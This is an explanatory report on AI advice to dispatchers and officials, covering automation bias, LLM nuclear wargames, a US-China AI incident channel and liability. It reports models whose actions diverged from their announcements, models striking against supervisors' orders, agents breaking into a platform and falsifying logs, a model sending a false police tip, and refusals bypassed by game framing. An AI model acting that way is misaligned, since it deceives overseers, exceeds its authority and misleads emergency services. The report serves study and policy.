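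People's confidence in their own answer may partly explain why some defer and others don't. In the laboratory experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, participants who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had initially been 66% confident on average, compared with 49% for those who gave way. A dispatcher who thinks she recognises a faint may resist an alert that contradicts her, whereas a manager looking at an unfamiliar flood map may accept almost any plausible advice. Training has to cover both situations because either person may be wrong.

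### What a conversation adds

The AI in the aircraft experiment gave a one-word answer, but a chatbot can add paragraphs of explanation to the same wrong answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models present invented content in the same fluent, confident style as facts, so users mistake that style for a sign of reliability. A person who is unsure often hesitates or qualifies the answer, but an official can't count on a language model to do the same.

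Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. An official might type, "The wind is from the north, so the western streets are safe for now, right?" If the model agrees because she suggested the answer, she may think two sources have reached the same conclusion, when the only source is her own guess. In the missile experiments, participants' confidence rose by about 16 points when the robot agreed with them, even though it agreed at random. An official should instead ask a neutral question, such as which streets are in danger, and not share her own view until the model has answered.

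Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted false information in a chatbot's answers and watched how 77 people from two universities used the chatbot. The participants ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip, with too little time to do it all without help. Those who accepted more of the false information tended to skip the instructions at the start and paste in whole sections of the chatbot's text. Some hesitated over a false answer and asked the chatbot about it, but still accepted it.

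Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is a poor substitute for checking another source. The study can't show that careful reading prevents over-reliance, since careful people may read more and also catch more errors for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language makes over-reliance worse, but found no study that had tested this directly. Researchers could test it by giving officials the same wrong advice as a bare label and as a confident paragraph.

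### Deciding before seeing the advice

An official can record her own judgment before she looks at the AI's. Participants in the aircraft and missile experiments all did this, and many still changed their minds. Those experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether deciding first made people defer less. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think harder about the AI's advice reduced over-reliance. But Liu and colleagues warn that such measures can also cause under-reliance and require more mental effort.

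I think the main benefit of deciding first is that it shows which decisions to check. In the earlier example, the official alone is right 80 times in 100 and the AI 90 times. If their mistakes are unrelated, the 100 decisions divide as follows:

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Official alone is right | 72 | 8 |
| Official alone is wrong | 18 | 2 |

She and the AI disagree on 18 + 8 = 26 of the 100 decisions. If she checks only these, and the check always finds the right answer, she gets 98 right, compared with 86 before. At two minutes per check, this takes 52 minutes instead of the 200 needed to check every decision. If she looks at the AI's answer first, she may adopt its mistakes without noticing a disagreement, and then she doesn't know which decisions to check.

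In practice, the dispatcher and the software often make mistakes on the same calls, because a muffled call, for example, is hard for both. If they share six mistakes instead of two, the same procedure gives 94 correct decisions, which is still a clear improvement. Recording a judgment should take only a few seconds if the dispatcher can press a single key.

When there is no time to check, the official needs a rule for disagreements with the AI. In this example, following the AI is better on average, since it is right in 18 of the 26. For an ambulance, a better rule may be to send one if either the dispatcher or the AI thinks the patient needs it. This wastes some trips, but it misses an emergency only when both miss it. It would be a bad rule for sending armed officers, because a false alarm can get someone killed.

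### Showing uncertainty and sources

Telling people how reliable a system is takes almost no time, but the effect seems to depend on who they are. Cadets in the aircraft experiment switched answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested. The same descriptions made almost no difference to comparable members of the public, so officials may need training before such a label is useful to them.

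The confidence label also has to be accurate. Language models are often poor at estimating how likely they are to be right, so a chatbot's "90% sure" may mean very little. A county can check these estimates against its own records. If the chatbot gave 90% in 50 past cases and was right in 35 of them, the screen should show 70% instead. Fifty cases give only a rough figure, and the county has to start counting again when the vendor changes the model.

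Explanations are less promising as a way to reduce deference. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, simulated an evacuation in which a robot pointed one way and the crowd went another. People were more likely to follow the robot when it explained itself, which is dangerous if the robot is wrong, though useful otherwise. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias in medicine and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

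Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that a model's explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. A linked source avoids this problem because an official can check the advice against it, however the model works. If the AI says a river has risen by a metre, a link to the gauge lets her confirm it in perhaps ten seconds.

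An official needs to be able to check the source quickly, because people defer more when advice is harder to verify. A link to a 60-page flood plan may reassure her without helping her, since she won't have time to read it. The software should open the plan at the relevant sentence. None of the experiments described here measured how much links to sources reduce over-reliance, so a county that adds links should test whether its staff open them.

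### A second person

Dispatchers often don't have time to ask a colleague to check the AI's advice, even though that might be safer than relying on one person. Norwegian emergency medical centres are required to answer 90% of calls within ten seconds. Dispatchers interviewed for *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* said that this target and their workload made them keep calls short and left fewer chances to consult a colleague or the physician on call. In calls where the Oslo centre failed to identify a stroke, the median assessment took 55 seconds, so a one-minute consultation would have more than doubled that time.

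Having a colleague check every decision is also inefficient. The official in the example follows the AI in 94 decisions, nine of them wrong, so the colleague would have to examine about ten decisions to find each error. It makes more sense to ask for a second opinion only when the official and the AI disagree, or when a mistake would be very hard to reverse. The colleague should hear the call or look at the map before seeing the AI's answer, because otherwise the AI's fluent explanation may mislead them both. The EU's legal duty of human oversight will achieve little if the overseer only reads the AI's conclusion.

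In a suspected cardiac arrest, the dispatcher should tell the caller to begin chest compressions before anyone checks the AI's advice. The chance of survival falls with every minute without compressions, and survival is unlikely after 15 minutes. A colleague can check the advice by listening in while the compressions continue.

### Lost skills and outages

An official who relies on an AI for years may become worse at doing the job without it. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this is more serious than losing mental arithmetic to calculators, because language models make more mistakes than calculators and can take over reasoning and judgment in general rather than one narrow task. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* (2026) raises a similar concern about trainee doctors who treat a model as an answer engine. These fears are reasonable, but much of their support comes from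 opinion papers and surveys, and neither work measures how dispatchers' skills change over several years.

There is better evidence that people adopt an AI's mistakes. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers withdrew it. The errors did not decline as participants practised without the AI, and the bias spread to ambiguous cases. If a dispatch centre's AI tends to treat confused callers as drunk, staff might keep doing so during an outage or after the vendor fixes the fault.

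Suppose an official who used to be right 80% of the time on her own falls to 70% after years of working with an AI. She is right 86% of the time with the AI, which is unavailable for 5% of her decisions, so she is right about 85% of the time overall. That is better than her original 80%, so the county would not see the decline in its yearly average. But when the AI is unavailable, she makes ten more mistakes per 100 decisions than she would have if the county had never bought it.

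Centres are most likely to lose the AI during a serious emergency, since the storm that causes the emergency may also cut the AI's internet connection. Neighbouring counties that use the same product may lose it at the same time, when they would normally lend each other staff. Each centre therefore needs paper or offline copies of its maps, contact lists and call scripts, and people who have recently used them.

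Training can improve dispatchers' own skills considerably. *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* cites a study in which education, targeted simulations and feedback raised dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrest from 89% to 95% and cut delayed recognition from 21% to 6%. The study didn't involve AI, and because it combined these measures, it's hard to tell how much the simulations contributed. Still, the improvement was larger than any the Copenhagen dispatchers gained from their software.

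A drill without the AI should include feedback on each decision, since unassisted practice alone didn't remove the errors people had inherited from the AI. Drills mostly take staff time. One hour a month for 20 dispatchers is 240 hours a year, which is a lot for a centre with many vacancies but probably less than it would need to retrain people after a long outage.

The centre should also run drills in which staff use the AI and some of its advice is deliberately wrong. If staff follow 18 of 20 planted errors, their over-reliance rate is 90%. The same drill also shows how often they reject correct advice. The centre can then test a new label or rule by repeating the drill and comparing both rates. Staff who know that a drill contains errors will look for them harder than usual, so over-reliance is probably higher in normal work than in the drill.

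## What do simulated international crises show about AI advice?

Researchers use wargames, in which players act for governments in an invented crisis, to study AI advice in confrontations between nuclear-armed states. They can't plant errors in an AI system's advice during a real confrontation and count how often officials follow them, as a dispatch centre can with its staff. Some researchers now have language models act for the governments. The models often escalate, sometimes as far as nuclear weapons, but researchers disagree about what this means for a minister who asks a model for advice.

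### How a language-model wargame works

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of the same model each play a nation. Each nation had a colour for a name, a short history and a set of goals. Some nations wanted to change the world order and others wanted to keep it. The game lasted 14 turns, each representing a day, and a turn went as follows:

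1. Each model received an account of the world and of what the other nations had done.
2. It wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning.
3. It chose up to three actions from a menu of 27, ranging from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack. It could also send messages.
4. A separate language model summarised the consequences, and the next day began.

The researchers then scored each action but did not show the models the scores. De-escalation counted −2 points, a status-quo action 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. A nation that took one de-escalating action, one posturing action and one non-violent escalation in a day scored −2 + 4 + 12 = 14. The day's escalation score was the average of the eight nations' scores.

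This average can be lower on a day with a nuclear attack than on a day without one. If one nation launches a nuclear attack while the other seven do nothing, the day's score is 60 / 8 = 7.5. If all eight nations posture twice, the score is 8. The number of violent and nuclear actions therefore matters more than the average.

Rivera and colleagues tested five models from 2023. All five escalated at the start, even in a scenario with no initial conflict, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. In that neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 averaged 20.9 escalation points and took about 1.2 nuclear actions per game, while GPT-4 averaged 9.8 points and took no violent action. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons in any scenario.

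The worst results came from GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear, and it once justified an attack by saying, "We have it! Let's use it." Ministries are unlikely to buy such a model, but the result suggests this training makes a large difference.

### Can the user reduce escalation?

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, replayed the neutral scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B, and tried changes that a user without technical training could make. One was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Another was to add a short instruction to the prompt. They ran ten games with each version:

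| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Instruction to weigh objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

With the de-escalation instruction, the model also stopped using nuclear weapons. A 50-word summary of research on escalation had much less effect, lowering the score by 8%. Escalation still rose during the game in every version. On the last day, the score was 11.1 with the original prompt and 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction.

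Elbaum and Panter call this a hard test because they expected a small model with little safety training to escalate more than the models in the earlier study. But if the scores from the two studies are comparable, the small model's original score of 6.37 was well below those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the test may have been easier than they intended.

Less escalation also doesn't necessarily mean better advice. The game doesn't measure whether a nation achieved its goals, so a model that surrendered whenever threatened could score very well. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge this and note that escalation is sometimes desirable in a real conflict.

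### Are the models more aggressive than human experts?

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 people who had backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or academia. The people formed 48 teams and played advisers to the US president. In the scenario, Chinese militia vessels confronted an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. The teams recommended when US forces could fire and how to use a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to plan what to do next.

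Three models played the same game separately, each simulating whole teams of advisers. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human experts did. The figure was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models did not resemble the experts more closely on this measure.

The models weren't consistently more aggressive than the humans. They were more likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models in this study as significantly more aggressive than the humans. Lamparth and colleagues say only that the models can be more aggressive, and they found no clear pattern after the misfire.

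Some of the models' other behaviour is more worrying for anyone seeking advice. Adding the president's instructions, which included avoiding an escalating crisis with China, made GPT-3.5 fire at Chinese vessels more often. Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change any model's choices. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, even when instructed to. A minister who asks a model to simulate a debate among advisers may therefore get the same opinion from all of them.

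### Newer models in nuclear crises

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

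In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited military targets. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. Two more games reached it through simulated accidents, in which the software replaced a model's chosen action with a more forceful one. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

The rules probably explain part of this result. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A state that made a concession while its opponent escalated lost territory and got nothing in return. But the rules can't explain all of the result, because two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns under them without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations.

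GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when the scenario had no deadline, but won six of eight when it had one. It used nuclear weapons in every game that had a deadline. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they belonged to. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, with four models and 80 games under each set of rules. War broke out in 65% of the ordinary games, but in all 80 games when the models knew that the game would last exactly ten periods. A known end gives a player less reason to cooperate, because nobody can retaliate after the last move. A real crisis seldom has such an end, so a minister's message that "we have one hour to decide" might not affect a model in the same way.

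In these games, the models acted as states. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues came closer to testing advice in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), where they asked eight models to recommend one course of action to a named country. These researchers are not the RAND team that surveyed emergency products, and some of them work for Scale AI, which develops AI for the US military. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

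The models recommended nuclear use in under 2% of their answers, but a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Averaged across the models, 31% of answers for North Korea recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with 10% for the United States. Countries have different nuclear doctrines, so this difference isn't necessarily bias.

The models also gave different answers to the same question. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time in answer to a question. A minister who asks once probably won't see that recommendation, but an aide who asks five times has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting it at least once, and could show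 the minister only that answer. Staff should therefore ask several times and report all the answers.

Consistent answers aren't necessarily safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on the escalation questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

The multiple-choice format may also make the advice look cruder than it would be in practice. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it in 19% of their answers. In those answers, they often combined existing options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, as a human adviser might well do.

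### A warning, or a badly written prompt?

Rivera et al. and Lamparth et al. urge governments to be cautious about relying on language models in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) goes further, arguing that nobody can yet verify whether a model will make a catastrophic decision. It cites a 2025 study in which some of 12 newer models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

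Elbaum and Panter reply that calls to restrict these models are premature, because careful settings and prompts can greatly reduce escalation. *The Prompt War* (2025) argues that games in which models play each other over many turns are too complex to show what drives the models' decisions.

The wording of a prompt affects the models' advice, which shows that escalation isn't a fixed property of the models. But it also means that an aide can push the advice in either direction, and a minister who reads only the answer won't know. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, adding sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and suggested a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four points for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It had no significant effect on the other five models.

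Wording can also determine whether a model answers at all. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game, all nine models took part. The other side couldn't retaliate in that game, so launching meant certain victory. According to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

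Elbaum and Panter's results are therefore good evidence against the claim that language models always escalate. They are much weaker evidence that a ministry can predict what its model will advise, because the study tested one small model in one scenario. A ministry planning to use a model should test the exact model, settings and prompt that its staff will use, and repeat the tests whenever any of these changes.

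Each study supports only a limited conclusion:

| Study | What the models did | What it can show | What it can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Played all eight nations | Models from 2023 could escalate without an initial conflict | What people would have done in the same game |
| Elbaum and Panter | Played the same game with different settings and prompts | A user can reduce one model's escalation | Whether the decisions were better, or whether larger models respond in the same way |
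| Lamparth and colleagues | Simulated teams of presidential advisers | How three older models differed from experts in one crisis | How current models would compare |
| Payne | Played rival nuclear leaders | A model can be restrained in one scenario and aggressive in another | How much the game's rules caused |
| Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues | Recommended an action to a named state | How much advice varies between models and between runs | Whether experts would give better advice |

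None of these studies measured what a human leader does after reading a model's advice. Let l be how often a leader would threaten nuclear force without any advice, m how often the model recommends it, and w the share of disagreements in which the leader gives way to the model. With the advice, the leader makes the threat at a rate of

l + w × (m − l).

Suppose a leader would make a nuclear threat in 5% of crises without advice, a model recommends one in 20%, and the leader gives the model's advice a weight of 25% and their own judgment 75%. The advice then raises the rate of threats from 5% to 8.75%. But if the leader would have made the threat in 30% of crises, the advice lowers the rate to 27.5%. A model that often recommends nuclear threats is therefore dangerous mainly if it recommends them more often than the leader would make them anyway.

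The wargames provide estimates of m only, and only for invented crises. The experiments on automation bias give some idea of w, but for quite different decisions. To measure the effect directly, researchers could give experienced officials the same simulated crisis with and without a model's recommendation and compare what they decide.

### What a crisis hotline is for

Communication between the players can reduce escalation. When the models in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* could send each other messages, 42.5% of games ended in war, compared with 65% when they could not.

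Governments set up crisis hotlines for a similar reason. These direct links let one government explain an ambiguous event before another mistakes it for an attack. The best-known one has connected Washington and Moscow since 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

The accidents in Payne's game show why such a link is useful but may not be enough. When an accident made an action more forceful, only the side that took the action knew it was an accident. An honest message could have corrected the other side's impression. But Claude reasoned that its own accident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing, so an opponent would have had reason to doubt a message that blamed an accident.

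### The US-China channel for AI incidents

After a summit in late September 2026, the United States and China each announced that they would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to hold more talks on AI's risks and benefits by the end of November. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reported that neither government had explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported that the two countries were still developing the channel.

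With the hotline proposed before the summit, the US and China could warn each other about a rogue AI system operating anywhere in the world, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. Either government could also explain that an autonomous system had done something that looked like an attack.

Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree somewhat about what the channel should cover. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely reason to send a message. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Limiting the channel to serious harm would keep out minor incidents, but a government might then wait until the damage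 was clear before warning the other.

A government can warn another only about incidents it knows of. Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Even then, a company has to notice an incident before it can report it. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the false homicide tip in Philadelphia.

The first account of an incident may also be wrong. VOA notes that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. A government that relied on such logs could send a sincere but false explanation. It should therefore separate what investigators have confirmed from what they suspect, and say when it will send the next update.

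### Should AI handle the messages?

The announcements quoted by ChinaTechNews don't mention using AI to translate, draft or authenticate messages. Payne expects AI to become more involved in "crisis communication" but doesn't discuss these three tasks, which carry quite different risks.

Machine translation could save time, especially at night when few interpreters are on duty. But a wrong tense could make a past attack sound like a current one and provoke the response the message was meant to prevent. The sender should include the original text, and a human translator should check the most important sentences before anyone acts on them.

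Using AI to draft messages needs more caution. In Payne's games, Claude's actions usually matched its announcements when the stakes were low, but at the middle levels of escalation 70% of its actions were more forceful than it had announced. An AI that only drafts messages wouldn't control a country's forces the way Claude did in the games, but it could still write a reassuring sentence that nobody had checked against what those forces were doing. An official who knows the facts should therefore write or check every factual claim.

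AI adds little to authentication. The two governments can exchange cryptographic keys in advance and sign each message. The false messages impersonating Rubio suggest that this is far more reliable than asking a model whether a message sounds genuine.

The people at each end also need practice. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Their organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, also runs CATALINK, a project to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict. Regular test messages about an invented incident would show whether the keys work and how long translation takes.

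## Which rules apply, and who answers for errors?

When an AI system misleads an official, the person harmed may have a claim against the agency, the software vendor or the developer of the underlying model, or may have no claim. Much depends on who could have prevented the error, and the first chance to prevent it comes before the agency buys the system.

### A translator for 911 texts

By September 2025, a city of 900,000 people in Ohio offered automatic translation in 55 languages to anyone who texted 911. The city's 911 centre had accepted texts in English since 2019, mainly for deaf people and for callers who can't safely speak. In *LLMs in the Real World*, Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) describe what they learned about the translation service. Downing, a social worker whose team helps immigrant victims of crime, had wanted to know what to tell her clients about it.

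A text reaches the dispatcher through an outside company's software, which uses Microsoft's Azure service to detect the language and translate the message. The dispatcher sees both the original and the translation but usually can't read the original. The texter is the person most likely to notice if the software mistakes her language for another, but she sees neither the name of the detected language nor the translation, and nobody tells her that a machine is translating.

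Court and Downing visited the centre with two colleagues, who tried the tool in Arabic and Nepali using phrases based on real text messages. Both had trouble. The tool was supposed to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety people rarely use in texts. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most Nepali speakers in the area text in Latin letters, and the Nepali tester wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. Messages in non-Latin scripts also worked on only one phone network, AT&T.

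These tests can't show how often the translations are wrong. The service was too new to have produced enough messages for statistics, and neither the centre nor the vendor had invited the researchers to run a larger evaluation. The researchers also couldn't establish for certain which model the product used. But they found that the product couldn't handle the way many residents write. The city could have discovered this before buying it by asking a few residents to send a text.

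The centre's staff had no evaluation data from the vendor either. The vendor's representative said the tool was meant to speed up the response to people with limited English, but nobody was measuring whether it did. No human translator checked the messages, even afterwards.

A buyer can work out how many test messages it needs. If a share e of translations contains a serious error, the chance of finding none in n messages is (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 6%, 50 messages would all be free of serious errors only about 5% of the time. So 50 good translations are fair evidence that the rate is below 6%, but there could still be a serious error in one of every 17 emergencies. Showing with similar confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 messages per language, or 16,500 for all 55. A city could start with the languages its residents use most and leave the others switched off until it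 has tested them.

### Who could have answered for a mistranslation?

Court and colleagues blame the lack of checking partly on common misconceptions. Buyers treat "AI" as a single technology, credit it with superhuman intelligence and assume that translation means swapping one word for another. They may also take a high benchmark score as proof that no dangerous errors remain, or expect software to solve a problem that requires more staff.

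The tool should also be compared with a human interpreter, not with no help at all, because US civil rights law requires emergency services to give people with limited English access in their own language. A local news report contrasted the tool with relying on interpreters, as though it would replace them, but the centre preferred voice calls and already provided human interpreters for them, using them for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024. The comparison counts less against the tool when a woman is hiding from an attacker, because a telephone interpreter can't help her if she can't speak. A rough translation may be the best she can get in the first minute, before a human translator joins the text conversation.

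If a mistranslation had sent the police to the wrong house, it would have been hard to say who was responsible. The centre relied on a vendor that had built its product on a model it didn't control. According to the centre's staff, Microsoft gave no access to the model or its training data. Ohio has a policy on AI for state bodies, but the city's departments had no equivalent.

Court and colleagues want vendors to publish translation accuracy for each language under emergency-like conditions. They also want both parties to see the translation, because a texter is more likely to know some English than a dispatcher is to know Nepali. That would be an easy way to catch errors. They accept, though, that long notices might slow or confuse people, and that somebody should test this.

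A different approach is to name the responsible person in advance. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, propose five principles for policymakers: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Under accountability, a specific person answers for each decision that a language model contributed to and can't pass that responsibility to the model. They applied this principle to their own paper. A model helped to prepare it and drafted its summary table, and they state that they take responsibility for the content.

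The same paper makes accountability depend on control and rigour, and the Ohio case shows why. A supervisor could have formally taken responsibility for the translator, but without test results or any way to inspect the model, she would only have taken the blame for errors she couldn't find. Dividing the responsibility would be fairer. The official who buys the tool should be responsible for testing it in the local languages, the vendor for announcing changes to the model, and the dispatcher for asking about a message that makes no sense.

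The CRAFT principles are voluntary and suit policymakers, who usually have time to check a model's output against original sources. A dispatcher can't do that during a call, so in a 911 centre most of the rigour has to come from testing the model beforehand.

### Dispatch software in the EU

The EU's AI Act makes some of this testing compulsory. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical crews, or to prioritise calls for them. Systems that sort emergency patients by urgency are also high-risk.

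The New Orleans tool, which decides whether a caller is reporting a known crash, would probably be high-risk if a European city used it. The Ohio translator probably wouldn't, because it neither classifies calls nor sets priorities. But if it translates "he collapsed" as "he fell asleep", the dispatcher will still give the call the wrong priority.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, and design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable those people to interpret the system's output correctly, to override or stop it, and to stay aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the article on human oversight calls automation bias. The dispatch centre must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

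Awareness is a weak standard, since participants in the missile-strike experiments had heard that the robot could be wrong and still often deferred to it. A provider might meet the duty with a page in the manual. Drills with planted errors would give a centre much better evidence of real oversight.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emergency-call systems. A system that a public authority already uses by then may have until August 2030. A European centre buying software today has to write these requirements into its contract if it wants them sooner.

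### What binds an American 911 centre?

US federal agencies already face similar requirements. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, calls an AI use high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that AI used for safety-critical functions of emergency services is high-impact. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, train the operators, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. Since April 2026, an agency that can't meet these requirements has had to stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

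The phrase "principal basis" is open to dispute. If a dispatcher follows the software's advice in 94 of 100 cases, as in the earlier example, the software's output is the principal basis in practice, even if the vendor claims that the software only advises and the dispatcher decides. An agency can settle this dispute by measuring how often its staff follow the advice.

The memorandum binds the Federal Emergency Management Agency but not a county 911 centre, where most of the decisions described so far take place. The centre has to comply with civil rights and disability law, any state rules on AI and procurement, and its own policies. Beyond these, it relies mainly on its contract with the vendor.

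The contract is especially important because lawsuits may not help. Many US states protect 911 centres and their staff from claims over ordinary negligence, and software contracts commonly limit what the vendor must pay. The family of somebody who died after a mistranslation might recover very little from either. The county could refuse to let the limit cover errors the vendor knew about and concealed. This wouldn't compensate every family, but it would give the vendor a strong reason to tell the centre what its product gets wrong.

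### AI callers on emergency lines

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 covers AI systems that telephone officials. It bans calls in an artificial or prerecorded voice to 911 and other emergency lines, including those of hospitals, fire services and police. It exempts calls with an emergency purpose and calls the recipient has consented to. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that "artificial" voices include those generated by AI.

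Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, federal trial courts no longer have to accept the FCC's reading of this law. The FCC's ruling will probably survive, though, because a court seems unlikely to decide that a computer-generated voice isn't artificial.

The dam operator's agent that called at 02:00 could lawfully have dialled 911 if the dam was leaking. It is less clear whether the call would have been lawful if the agent was mistaken. The statute refers to the purpose of the call, which suggests that an honest error is allowed. The FCC's rules refer to calls made necessary by a situation affecting health and safety, which might require a real danger. The first reading seems better, because the second would make it illegal for a phone to call for help after mistaking a skier's fall for a car crash.

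Calling an emergency line to test the connection or report an ordinary water level has no emergency purpose, so an agent needs consent to do it. The county can give consent in writing when it exchanges code words with the operator, and say which lines the agent may use.

A recipient can sue for $500 per unlawful call, and a court can triple this if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. The basic claim doesn't require proof that anyone knew what the AI would say, which makes it easier to bring against a company than a charge of false reporting. But it applies only to calls, so it wouldn't have covered the invented homicide tip, which Claude sent through a web form.

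### Can a false-report law reach a developer?

Pennsylvania's law on false reports seems at first to fit the Philadelphia tip closely. A person commits an offence by pretending to give the police information about a crime when he knows he has none. The model's tip included a claim to remember seeing someone near the scene, but the model had no such memory.

The law applies to "a person", which excludes a computer program but can include a company, because Pennsylvania's criminal code counts corporations as persons where relevant. It would be harder to prove that the company knew, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that any Anthropic employee knew of the tip when the model sent it. The company's later delay in telling the police may deserve criticism, but it isn't the same offence.

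A prankster who orders an AI agent to report a bomb is much easier to prosecute. He knows the report is false, and he has used the agent as he might use a telephone. California's law on false emergency reports expressly covers someone who causes a report to be made, and a person convicted under it may have to pay for the emergency response.

The hardest case lies between these two. Suppose a developer learns that one in 100,000 of its test runs sends the police an invented report, and then does another 1,000,000 runs without changing anything. It should expect about ten more false reports, and the chance of none is about 0.005%. The developer is practically certain that some runs will send false reports, though it doesn't know which ones. A prosecutor could argue that this amounts to knowledge, but the defence would reply that the law requires knowledge about a particular report. Legislators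 could settle the question more clearly than a court could by extending an old statute.

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused harm, but doesn't have to prove knowledge. In Philadelphia a spam filter caught the tip, so there was hardly any harm to claim for. Even when police respond to a false report, many US courts won't let a city recover the ordinary cost of the response unless a statute allows it.

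A sensible statute would make an organisation pay that cost if its AI agent sent a false emergency report because the organisation lacked reasonable safeguards. It shouldn't make organisations pay for every false alarm, because companies would then probably withdraw crash detectors and medical alarms that save lives.

Developers also face claims for failing to report. British Columbia has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the use of ChatGPT in connection with the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Like a legal duty to report, the risk of a large judgment would push companies to report doubtful cases, so lawmakers who penalize companies for not reporting also need to consider the harm from false reports.

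### When must a developer report an incident?

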